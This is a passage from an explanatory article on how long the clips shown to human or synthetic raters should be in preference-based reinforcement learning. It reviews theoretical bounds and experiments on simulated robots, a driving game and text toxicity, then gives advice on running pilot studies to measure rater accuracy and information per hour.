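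If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the score for a 100-step episode has a standard deviation of 10. Cutting the episode into four gives each score an error with a standard deviation of 5, and adding the four scores brings it back to √4 × 5 = 10. Choosing the best policy depends on the return for the whole episode, which the shorter clips estimate no more precisely. They also can't reduce saturation, because the scores have no upper limit. Human scores may behave differently, since people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores on clips of any length.

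Both analyses treat every state separately, which is impractical for a robot or a video game. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends them to tasks where known features describe each step and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The agent can then apply what it learns in one state to others with similar features. The bounds for good-or-bad ratings keep the same exponential factor, and those for numerical scores still have none. Both now depend on the number of features instead of the numbers of states and actions.

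Liu and colleagues also allowed clips of different lengths within an episode. In their bound for ratings, a clip of ℓ steps contributes a cost of

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}}+2+e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

and the cumulative regret grows with the square root of the total. Suppose r_max is 0.5 and a 20-step episode is cut in two. Two 10-step clips cost about 150 each, or 301 together. A 5-step clip and a 15-step clip cost 14 and 1,810, so the total is six times as high and its square root 2.5 times. One long clip costs more than the short one saves, which makes equal lengths best under this analysis.

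The calculation doesn't rule out a benefit from cutting an episode where the robot starts a new stage of the task. The cost formula assumes that a clip might earn the maximum reward at every step, so 15 steps of standing still count the same as 15 steps of fast running. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a different algorithm or proof could show a benefit from cutting by content.

### What the rating simulations show

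Du and colleagues simulated 30,000 episodes of 100 steps in a task with 9 states, with 1 to 100 clips per episode. Cumulative regret fell rapidly as the number of clips increased. Regret hardly changed in a smaller task with numerical scores.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24-step episodes with a maximum step reward of 0.1. They also tried cutting episodes into four and six clips of unequal length. Clips of equal length did best, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more uneven, especially when one clip was very long.

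Saturation can't fully explain the result with 24-step episodes. The largest possible episode return is 2.4, which a rater would call good 92% of the time, so ratings of whole episodes still varied. The learning algorithm probably contributed too. It adds random noise to the estimated rewards to make the agent explore, and this noise grows with clip length by the same exponential factor as the bound. Long clips might hurt a different algorithm less in training runs of this length.

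### When raters also judge what comes next

The ratings in these two papers depend only on what happens inside the clip. *SP3O* assumes that raters compare clips and also consider what will happen afterwards. Its score for a clip is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r_k \;+\; \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q$$

The sum is the total discounted reward of every step except the last. $\hat Q$ is the return the rater expects from the last step onward if the agent continues with the policy shown in the clip. This expectation can be wrong by up to ν in either direction. The score is a discounted bootstrapped return, and the rater's choice again follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

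The researchers consider this more realistic than regret because a rater doesn't need to know the best policy to guess what the robot on the screen will do next.

To study clip length, *SP3O* asks how accurately the average clip score can estimate the value of a policy. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{L\,\log(2/\delta)/N}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term comes from having a limited number of clips. Step rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a discounted return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. With N fixed, longer clips leave fewer scores to average, so doubling L raises this term by 41%. A smaller δ gives more confidence in the bound but makes the bound wider.

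The second term comes from the rater's mistaken expectations about what happens after the clip ends. With a longer clip, these expectations concern a later part of the future, which is discounted more heavily. More labels don't reduce this term, because the proof allows for all the mistakes being in the same direction.

The table evaluates the bound for γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ν = 20.

| Clip length (steps) | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
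|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 20.2 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 25.8 | 16.5 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 26.6 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| 230 | 31.1 | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 38.8 | 12.5 | 4.2 |

With a viewing budget of 10,000 steps, the bound is lowest for one-step clips. With 100,000 steps, it is lowest for clips of about 230 steps, and with a million, about 370. A larger budget leaves enough clips to average even when each is long, so it becomes worthwhile to use longer clips to reduce the rater's mistakes.

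### How far to trust the formula

The best clip length depends heavily on ν, which a designer can't easily measure. If ν is 5 instead of 20, one-step clips are best even with a viewing budget of 100,000 steps.

The second term is also a worst case. If raters overestimate the future of both clips by the same amount, the mistake cancels in the comparison. If their mistakes are independent and average to zero, collecting more labels reduces their effect. Both cases favour shorter clips than the table suggests. But the rater's mistake shrinks with clip length only because of the discount. A rater who cares about later rewards as much as earlier ones may still be badly wrong about the future after a 230-step clip.

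The bound also leaves out saturation. It assumes that the algorithm can observe each clip's score, but a rater only says which clip is better. Over 230 steps, a steady advantage of 0.1 per step adds up to 23 before discounting and about 9 after it, so a rater would almost never choose the worse clip. The algorithm would then need a huge number of answers to recover the difference in scores. The analysis by Du and colleagues includes saturation but ignores expectations about the future. A designer can't simply combine the two results, because the bound concerns ratings and the analysis concerns comparisons.

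With γ = 0.99, the bound also never gives a best length between 2 and 49 steps, whatever the values of N and ν. In the example, the best length stays at 1 step as the budget grows, until N is about 19,000, and then jumps to more than 110. The bound can show whether the best length should rise or fall, but this jump is a reason not to rely on the exact lengths it gives.

### Tests on simulated robots

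The researchers tested the prediction on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, with 1,000-step episodes. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps, in increments of five, at six viewing budgets. The budgets ranged from about 5,600 to 180,000 steps per policy update, or from one-sixteenth to twice the budget in their main experiment. Each result is an average over 4,000 training runs. The best clip lengths rose with the budget, as the bound predicts, but they were in a range that never contains the formula's best length.

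The labels came from a synthetic rater, a program that calculated $\hat Q$ from the rewards the agent went on to earn in the recorded episode. This estimate could differ from the policy's average performance because the recording was lucky or unlucky, but it didn't include the errors a person makes by misunderstanding what the robot is doing. The experiment therefore can't show how large those errors are or how quickly longer clips reduce them.

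The program also answered 50 times for every pair, and the algorithm used the share of answers favouring each clip to estimate the difference in scores. If 49 of 50 answers favour one clip, the estimated difference is log 49, or about 3.9. One answer per pair would indicate only which clip scored higher. With 50-step clips and 1,000-step episodes, the main robot experiment used 900 pairs in each of 100 updates, or 4.5 million answers in total. Metcalf and colleagues collected 50 human answers per pair, but for a few hundred pairs at a time.

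In that experiment, the researchers compared *SP3O* at clip lengths of 5, 20 and 50 steps with Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, which all learn from whole episodes. They varied the episode length and measured the final reward per step, averaged over 100 runs.

| Robot | Clips | Whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Improves with longer episodes | Online DPO improves, P3O stays level, ZPG gets worse |
| HalfCheetah | Stays level | P3O stays level, Online DPO and ZPG get worse |
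| Swimmer | Improves with longer episodes | All three get worse |

At the longest episode length, at least one of the three clip lengths beat every whole-episode method on each robot. This supports using clips when episodes are long, but clips also came with many more answers because the researchers matched the number of steps in the pairs. For Online DPO and P3O, 50-step clips came with 20 times as many answers as 1,000-step episodes did. People, unlike a program, would not provide the extra answers for free.

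The synthetic rater's settings also kept saturation from worsening with length. For whole episodes, the program multiplied the difference in returns by 10 and divided by the episode length before applying the logistic function. For clips of any length, it multiplied the difference in scores by 0.1 (0.01 for Swimmer). The same difference in average reward then produced about the same split of answers in every case. Without this scaling, the labels on long episodes might have been less informative.

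### Sentences as clips

*SP3O* also includes a test on text, with sentences in place of clips. The researchers trained GPT-J, a language model from 2021, to continue provocative prompts without producing toxic text. A program called Detoxify scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1, and the synthetic rater preferred the text with the lower score if the two scores differed by at least 0.05. The researchers left out pairs with a smaller difference.

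At each training step, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of eight prompts. For the whole-text methods, the rater compared the two continuations of each prompt, giving eight pairs. For the clip method, the researchers split the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, so that the rater would read about the same amount of text either way.

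With 64-token continuations, training on sentences gave better results than Online DPO and about the same as P3O. When the researchers lengthened the continuations to 128 and 256 tokens, training on sentences reduced toxicity in fewer steps, while Online DPO and P3O, which compare whole texts, became slower. Longer continuations contain more sentences, so they provide more sentence pairs, but the number of whole-text pairs stays at eight. As with the robots, the gain may come largely from the extra labels.

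Toxicity also suits short clips, because a rater can usually recognise an insult from the sentence that contains it. A rater judging whether an argument is sound may need to read the surrounding sentences. The program scored each sentence on its own and made no guess about what would follow, so this test doesn't involve the end value that the theory is about.

### Budgeting time instead of steps

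Both analyses measure the budget in steps of video and leave out the fixed time that each label takes. Suppose a robot acts 20 times a second, the clips play side by side, and each label takes 2 seconds plus the length of the clip. Under the bound, the best clip length for 10,000 steps of viewing is one step, which requires 5,000 labels and at least 2.8 hours of work. For 100,000 steps, the best length is 230 steps, which requires 217 labels and about 49 minutes, less than a third of the time for ten times as much video.

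A designer can correct the formula by treating the fixed time as extra steps. In this example, 40 steps would play in 2 seconds, so the first term becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L+40)\,\log(2/\delta)/N}}{1-\gamma}$$

N is now the number of steps the rater could watch if they spent all their working time watching. With N = 10,000, about four minutes of work, the best length rises from 1 step to about 85. The bound changes little between 50 and 130 steps, so the exact choice within that range hardly matters. With N = 100,000, the best length rises only from 230 to 240 steps, because 40 steps add little to a clip that long.

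Neither analysis allows for lapses of attention during long clips, or for the fatigue of judging thousands of short ones.

The formulas also assume that people judge clips of any length equally well. Suppose instead that a rater's error in adding up the rewards grows by 0.05 per step, a rate invented for illustration. Adding 0.05 × L to the original bound shortens the best length for a budget of 100,000 steps from 230 steps to about 90. To calculate the best length, a designer therefore needs to know how quickly such errors grow as well as the viewing budget.

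## Testing clip lengths before collecting labels

Before paying for thousands of labels, a designer can run a small trial to see how quickly raters' errors grow. Published experiments help narrow down which lengths to try, although most compare lengths under unequal conditions.

### Experiments that varied the length

*LEMUR* presents a method for training agents to satisfy several raters with conflicting wishes. It compares clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps on a version of the running robot HalfCheetah. One synthetic rater preferred fast running, and the other a slow gait that saves energy. Each rater gave 300 labels, and the results are averages of five training runs at each clip length. Agents trained on the shorter clips learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. Agents trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

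The researchers suggest that longer clips may help by giving the reward network more context. But the longer clips also contained more behaviour, so each rater's 300 labels covered 600 steps with one-step clips, 21,000 with 35-step clips and 30,000 with 50-step clips.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared clips of 25 and 200 steps. Their method learns from unlabelled recordings how an agent's behaviour unfolds, then uses labels to find the behaviour that raters want. They expected the longer clips to work better, but the two lengths gave similar results on most tasks with the two-legged Walker. Their explanation is that walking repeats itself, so a short clip already shows what matters.

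Performance dropped noticeably with 25-step clips on one task, in which the Walker has to walk. Yang and colleagues conclude in their discussion of the training curves that Walker tasks benefit from longer clips and that a four-legged robot is less sensitive to length. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the method is relatively insensitive to length, and one weak result on one task is not enough to settle the question.

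They also saw weak results on a task where a point moves through a maze. The 25-step clips were so fragmented that they often didn't show which way the point was heading. However, the recordings included few visits to one of the goals, so short clips may be only part of the problem.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels on whole episodes and then shortened only the part that a reward function scored. The episodes were races of 2,040 to 12,407 steps in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving game. Experts watched 21 groups of three to five race videos and ranked the videos in each group from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs.

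The trajectory alignment coefficient, or TAC, measures how well a reward function agrees with such labels. Without ties, it is

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{\text{pairs in agreement}-\text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

so 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues calculated it from pieces of 50 to 1,000 steps. Pieces of at least 500 steps gave results comparable to whole races, while shorter pieces matched the human labels less well.

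In this study, 500 steps are between 4% and 25% of a race. Shorter clips may have done worse because they often miss rare events such as collisions. In another part of the study, agents trained to drive aggressively averaged 24 collisions per race, and agents trained to drive timidly averaged one. If a race lasts 8,000 steps and collisions happen at random, a 50-step clip of an aggressive race has a 14% chance of containing a collision, and a 500-step clip has a 78% chance.

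The experts never judged the short pieces, so the experiment measures how much of a race a reward function needs to reproduce their rankings. A person might need to see more or less.

The test of seven lengths in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also used synthetic labels, and its results were mixed.

### What a fixed number of labels hides

An experiment that uses the same number of synthetic labels for every clip length favours long clips, because it leaves out the extra time and fatigue they would cause a human rater. A result in favour of short clips is therefore stronger evidence than one in favour of long clips, which may come from the design of the experiment.

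The difference between 50 and 35 steps in *LEMUR* is therefore weak evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the robot acts 20 times a second and each label takes 2 seconds plus the length of the clip. A person who gives 300 labels on 50-step clips could give 360 on 35-step clips in the same time. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra 60 labels would close the gap.

The objection does not invalidate the poor result for one-step clips. The same formula gives at most 660 one-step labels in that time, and probably fewer, because very short clips save people less time than the formula predicts. Those labels would cover about 1,300 steps of behaviour instead of 30,000. One-step clips would probably do even worse with people, who find them hard to understand. The same reasoning supports the one-step ablation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

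The similar results that Yang and colleagues found on most Walker tasks remain informative too. A 200-step clip contains eight times as much behaviour as a 25-step clip, so if it doesn't produce a better agent from the same number of labels, a designer who pays for rater time should prefer the shorter clip. The drop on the walking task is less informative, because more labels on short clips might have removed it.

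The Gran Turismo 7 result doesn't have this flaw, because the experts watched whole races whatever the length of the scored piece. Taranovic and colleagues' finding that shorter clips in policy updates lower success also avoids it, because the labels stayed the same. The robot experiment in *SP3O* fixed the number of steps viewed, which is fairer than fixing the number of labels but doesn't account for the time a person needs to answer.

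*LEMUR* also shows how the flaw can affect a conclusion. It compared random pairs with pairs on which the reward network was most uncertain, and found that the uncertain pairs helped only a little. It concluded that the amount of behaviour in each label matters much more than the choice of clips. But longer clips take raters more time to watch, while choosing better pairs adds nothing to their work, so a designer may prefer a small gain from better pairs to a larger gain from longer clips.

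### Setting up a pilot

A pilot should compare clips ranging from under a second to a full sub-task, such as reaching for a door handle and pulling the door open. One or two lengths in between are enough at first. If the sub-task takes 16 seconds, the designer could try 0.5, 1, 4 and 16 seconds.

Clips of every length should come from the same recordings, which the designer can do by picking moments at random and cutting a clip of each length around every moment. Otherwise the long clips might happen to show a better agent, and the test would confuse the effect of length with the effect of skill. The recordings should include both clumsy and skilled behaviour, because raters in the study by Metcalf and colleagues agreed much more once the robot moved well. Each rater should see a given moment at only one length, since remembering the long clip would help them judge the short one.

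If episodes can end early, some clips should too. For the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 pairs, 72 of which included a clip that ended early.

Raters in the pilot should be the people who will label the real data, or people like them. In a human test of *LEMUR*, two of the researchers each labelled 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than 9 seconds per label. They knew the task and the method, so contractors may need longer. The total time also doesn't show how long raters spent watching and how long they spent deciding. The pilot should record the time of every answer and leave out the first few, when raters are still learning.

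About a fifth of the pairs should appear twice, well apart in the sequence, with the left and right clips swapped the second time. Without the swap, a rater who always presses the left button would seem perfectly consistent.

Raters also need separate buttons for "equal" and "cannot tell". If they choose "cannot tell" much less often as clips get longer, the shorter clips probably lack context.

Finally, a second group of raters should answer the same question about the same clips, with several seconds of extra video before and after each clip and marks showing where it begins and ends. If their preferences often differ from the first group's, the clips leave out something raters consider important. The original labels may still be right, because raters may blame a clip for a fall that happens after it ends.

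### Estimating accuracy from repeated pairs

Suppose one clip in each pair is better, and a rater picks it with probability p. The rater gives the same answer twice by being right both times or wrong both times, so the chance of agreement is

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Solving for p gives

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If a rater repeats 74.5% of their answers, the estimate of p is 0.85. This is higher than the share of repeated answers because two answers differ when only one of them is a mistake.

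The formula assumes that p is the same for every pair and greater than one half, and that an error the first time doesn't make an error the second time more likely. Raters who remember their first answer, or who consistently judge by the wrong thing, will look more accurate than they are.

Pairs that vary in difficulty also distort the estimate. A rater who is always right on half of the pairs and guesses on the other half has a true accuracy of 0.75. When they label the pairs again, they repeat all their answers on the easy pairs and half of those on the hard pairs. Their overall agreement is therefore 75%, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 0.85.

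The labels from the second group, who saw more context, help to check for these problems. If that group is right with probability q, and the groups make their mistakes independently, the two agree with probability

$$m=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With q = 0.9 and agreement of 78%, p is again 0.85. If the estimate of p is 0.85 from repeated pairs but 0.65 from the comparison with the second group, the raters are probably answering consistently without seeing what they need to see.

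In a simulator with a known reward function, a designer can also compare the labels with the true partial returns. Yang and colleagues did this with existing human labels for a robot hand handling a pen. In two sets of recordings, 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the true reward. With about 100 labels in a set, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The raters may have been unable to judge the movements, or may have cared about something the reward function doesn't measure. Some of the clips were 100 steps long, so fairly long clips don't guarantee accurate labels.

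### An invented example

The table shows invented results for three of the four lengths. Each label takes 3 seconds plus the length of the clip. The information per label is 1 − H(p), where H is the binary entropy function. This calculation assumes that both answers are equally likely overall.

| Clip duration | Time per label | Same answer on repeat | Accuracy | Bits per label | Labels per hour | Bits per hour |
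|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 seconds | 58% | 0.70 | 0.12 | 900 | 107 |
| 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 74.5% | 0.85 | 0.39 | 514 | 201 |
| 16 seconds | 19 seconds | 82% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 189 | 101 |

The 4-second clips provide about twice as much information per hour as the 1-second or 16-second clips, even though the 1-second clips produce the most labels and the 16-second clips have the most accurate ones.

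"Cannot tell" answers lower these figures. If raters can't judge 20% of the 1-second pairs, an hour yields 720 usable labels, and the information falls from 107 to 85 bits.

Labelling 100 pairs twice at each of the three lengths takes about 100 minutes, but such a small pilot leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% range is about 0 to 250 bits an hour for the 1-second clips, 130 to 280 for the 4-second clips and 75 to 130 for the 16-second clips. This is strong evidence against the longest clips, but it doesn't show which of the other two lengths is better.

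The range is widest for short clips because repeated answers are a poor measure of accuracy when a rater is close to guessing. When accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the chance of repeating an answer rises only from 50% to 52%, while agreement with a very reliable second group would rise by nearly ten percentage points. If the shortest clips look promising, a designer with limited time should therefore spend more of it on comparisons with longer context.

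### Checking the reward on whole episodes

Bits per hour don't measure whether the labels cover everything the agent needs to learn, so the next step is to fit a reward function for each clip length and test it on episodes not used in the fitting.

The labels for each reward function should take the same amount of rater time to collect. In the example, a rater can give 900 labels in an hour on 1-second clips, 514 on 4-second clips and 189 on 16-second clips. Giving every length 189 labels would repeat the flaw in the published experiments. The designer should also fit each reward function several times from different random starting points, since one lucky fit can change how the clip lengths rank.

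For the test, someone ranks whole episodes that were not used for fitting. Ranking five episodes gives ten pairs, so six groups of five give 60. These 60 pairs provide less evidence than 60 separate judgements, because pairs within a group are not independent. Some of the episodes should differ in length, because an unwanted constant in the step rewards can't be detected when all episodes are the same length.

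Some tasks have a measurable outcome that can replace human rankings. To learn a reward for fast driving, Muslimani and colleagues ranked 56 recorded drives by lap time, which gave 1,429 pairs without anyone judging the videos. A designer can use such a measurement to test clip lengths even if they plan to learn from human labels.

TAC is a convenient score for this test. If the learned returns agree with the ranking on 48 of 60 pairs and disagree on 12, TAC is 0.6. The margin of error would be about 0.2 even if all 60 pairs were independent, so a clip length that scores 0.7 isn't clearly better than one that scores 0.6. Muslimani and colleagues recalculated TAC on random samples of 25 to 100 of their 118 driving pairs. The average stayed about the same, but scores from smaller samples varied more.

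A high TAC doesn't guarantee a good agent, because a reward function can rank the recorded episodes well and still reward behaviour that none of them contains. In the same study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning wrote reward functions by hand for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. One reward function with a TAC of 0.68 produced agents that never landed on the pad, while another with a TAC of 0.62 produced agents that always did.

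The designer should therefore also train a few agents on each learned reward and have raters judge the new episodes. This takes computing time but little rater time, and it can expose problems such as a robot arm that keeps closing its gripper. If two lengths produce equally good agents, the one that takes raters less mental effort is better for a long labelling project.

### Signs that clips are too short or too long

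The table lists problems that may appear in the pilot or later, during the main labelling work.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening the clips hardly reduces the time per label | Too short | Lengthen them until the time starts to rise |
| Many "cannot tell" answers disappear when raters see earlier video | Too short | Add a lead-in or show the agent's status |
| Most pairs are ties because nothing happens | Too short | Lengthen the clips or select more clips with events |
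| Preferences often reverse when raters see what happens next | Too short | Include the outcome, or pair clips that end in similar states |
| Raters repeat fewer answers as clips get longer | Too long | Shorten the clips or allow replays |
| Raters give the same answers when they see only the last second | Too long | Cut the earlier part, if it doesn't matter to the task |
| Nearly every label agrees with a confident prediction | Too long | Shorten the clips or pair more similar behaviour |
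| Raters disagree about whether a good start outweighs a bad end | Too long | Cut the clip between the two events |

Most of these signs have other possible causes. Early in training, raters may answer "cannot tell" because the robot moves at random, and longer clips won't help. Confident predictions may mean that the system chose pairs that were too easy. To check whether length is the cause, the designer can show the same moments at a different length and change nothing else.

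If the outcome comes ten seconds after the action that caused it, a clip long enough to show both is probably too long for a rater to judge every moment fairly. Using some pairs of short clips and fewer pairs of long ones may then work better than choosing one compromise length. The short clips can show how well the agent carries out each movement, and the long clips can show whether those movements achieve the goal. Both clips in a pair should still have the same length.

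### Letting the length change

Zhang and colleagues suggested letting raters adjust the clip length. An interface could start with a short pair and offer a button that extends both clips by a second. Raters could then answer easy pairs quickly and spend more time on difficult ones. The human tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and in *LEMUR* used fixed lengths, so they don't show how people would use such a button.

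Both clips must be extended by the same number of steps, so that a constant added to every step's reward still cancels when the clips are compared. The extra steps should come from the original recording, so that each clip remains a continuous piece of behaviour.

Raters would probably stop as soon as they felt sure, which changes what their labels mean. Suppose a rater extends every pair until the partial returns differ by 3. If one robot earns 0.1 more per step, the rater stops after 30 steps, and if it earns 0.05 more, after 60. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 95% chance of choosing the better clip in both cases, so the labels alone would look the same. The system should also record the length at which the rater stopped, which shows that the first difference is twice as large. The standard formula accounts for the number of steps in each clip but not for the rater's decision to stop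 there.

A system could also extend clips automatically after a "cannot tell" answer, but in the invented example this would be worse than using 4-second clips from the start. Suppose raters can't judge 20% of the 1-second pairs and then see 4-second versions of them. Each pair takes 5.4 seconds on average. If the accuracies in the table still hold, an hour yields about 115 bits, compared with 201 for 4-second clips alone. To match the 4-second clips, raters would have to be right about 80% of the time on the short clips they chose to answer, instead of 70%.

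The algorithm can instead lengthen the clips on a schedule, as it did in Frye and Feige's plant-watering game. Each increase in length came with new labels, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of longer clips from that of more labels.

Clips may need to become longer during training, because two good agents are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. But better agents may also finish each stage sooner, so a clip of the same length covers more of the task. Repeating a small pilot whenever the agent's behaviour changes noticeably would show whether to lengthen or shorten the clips.
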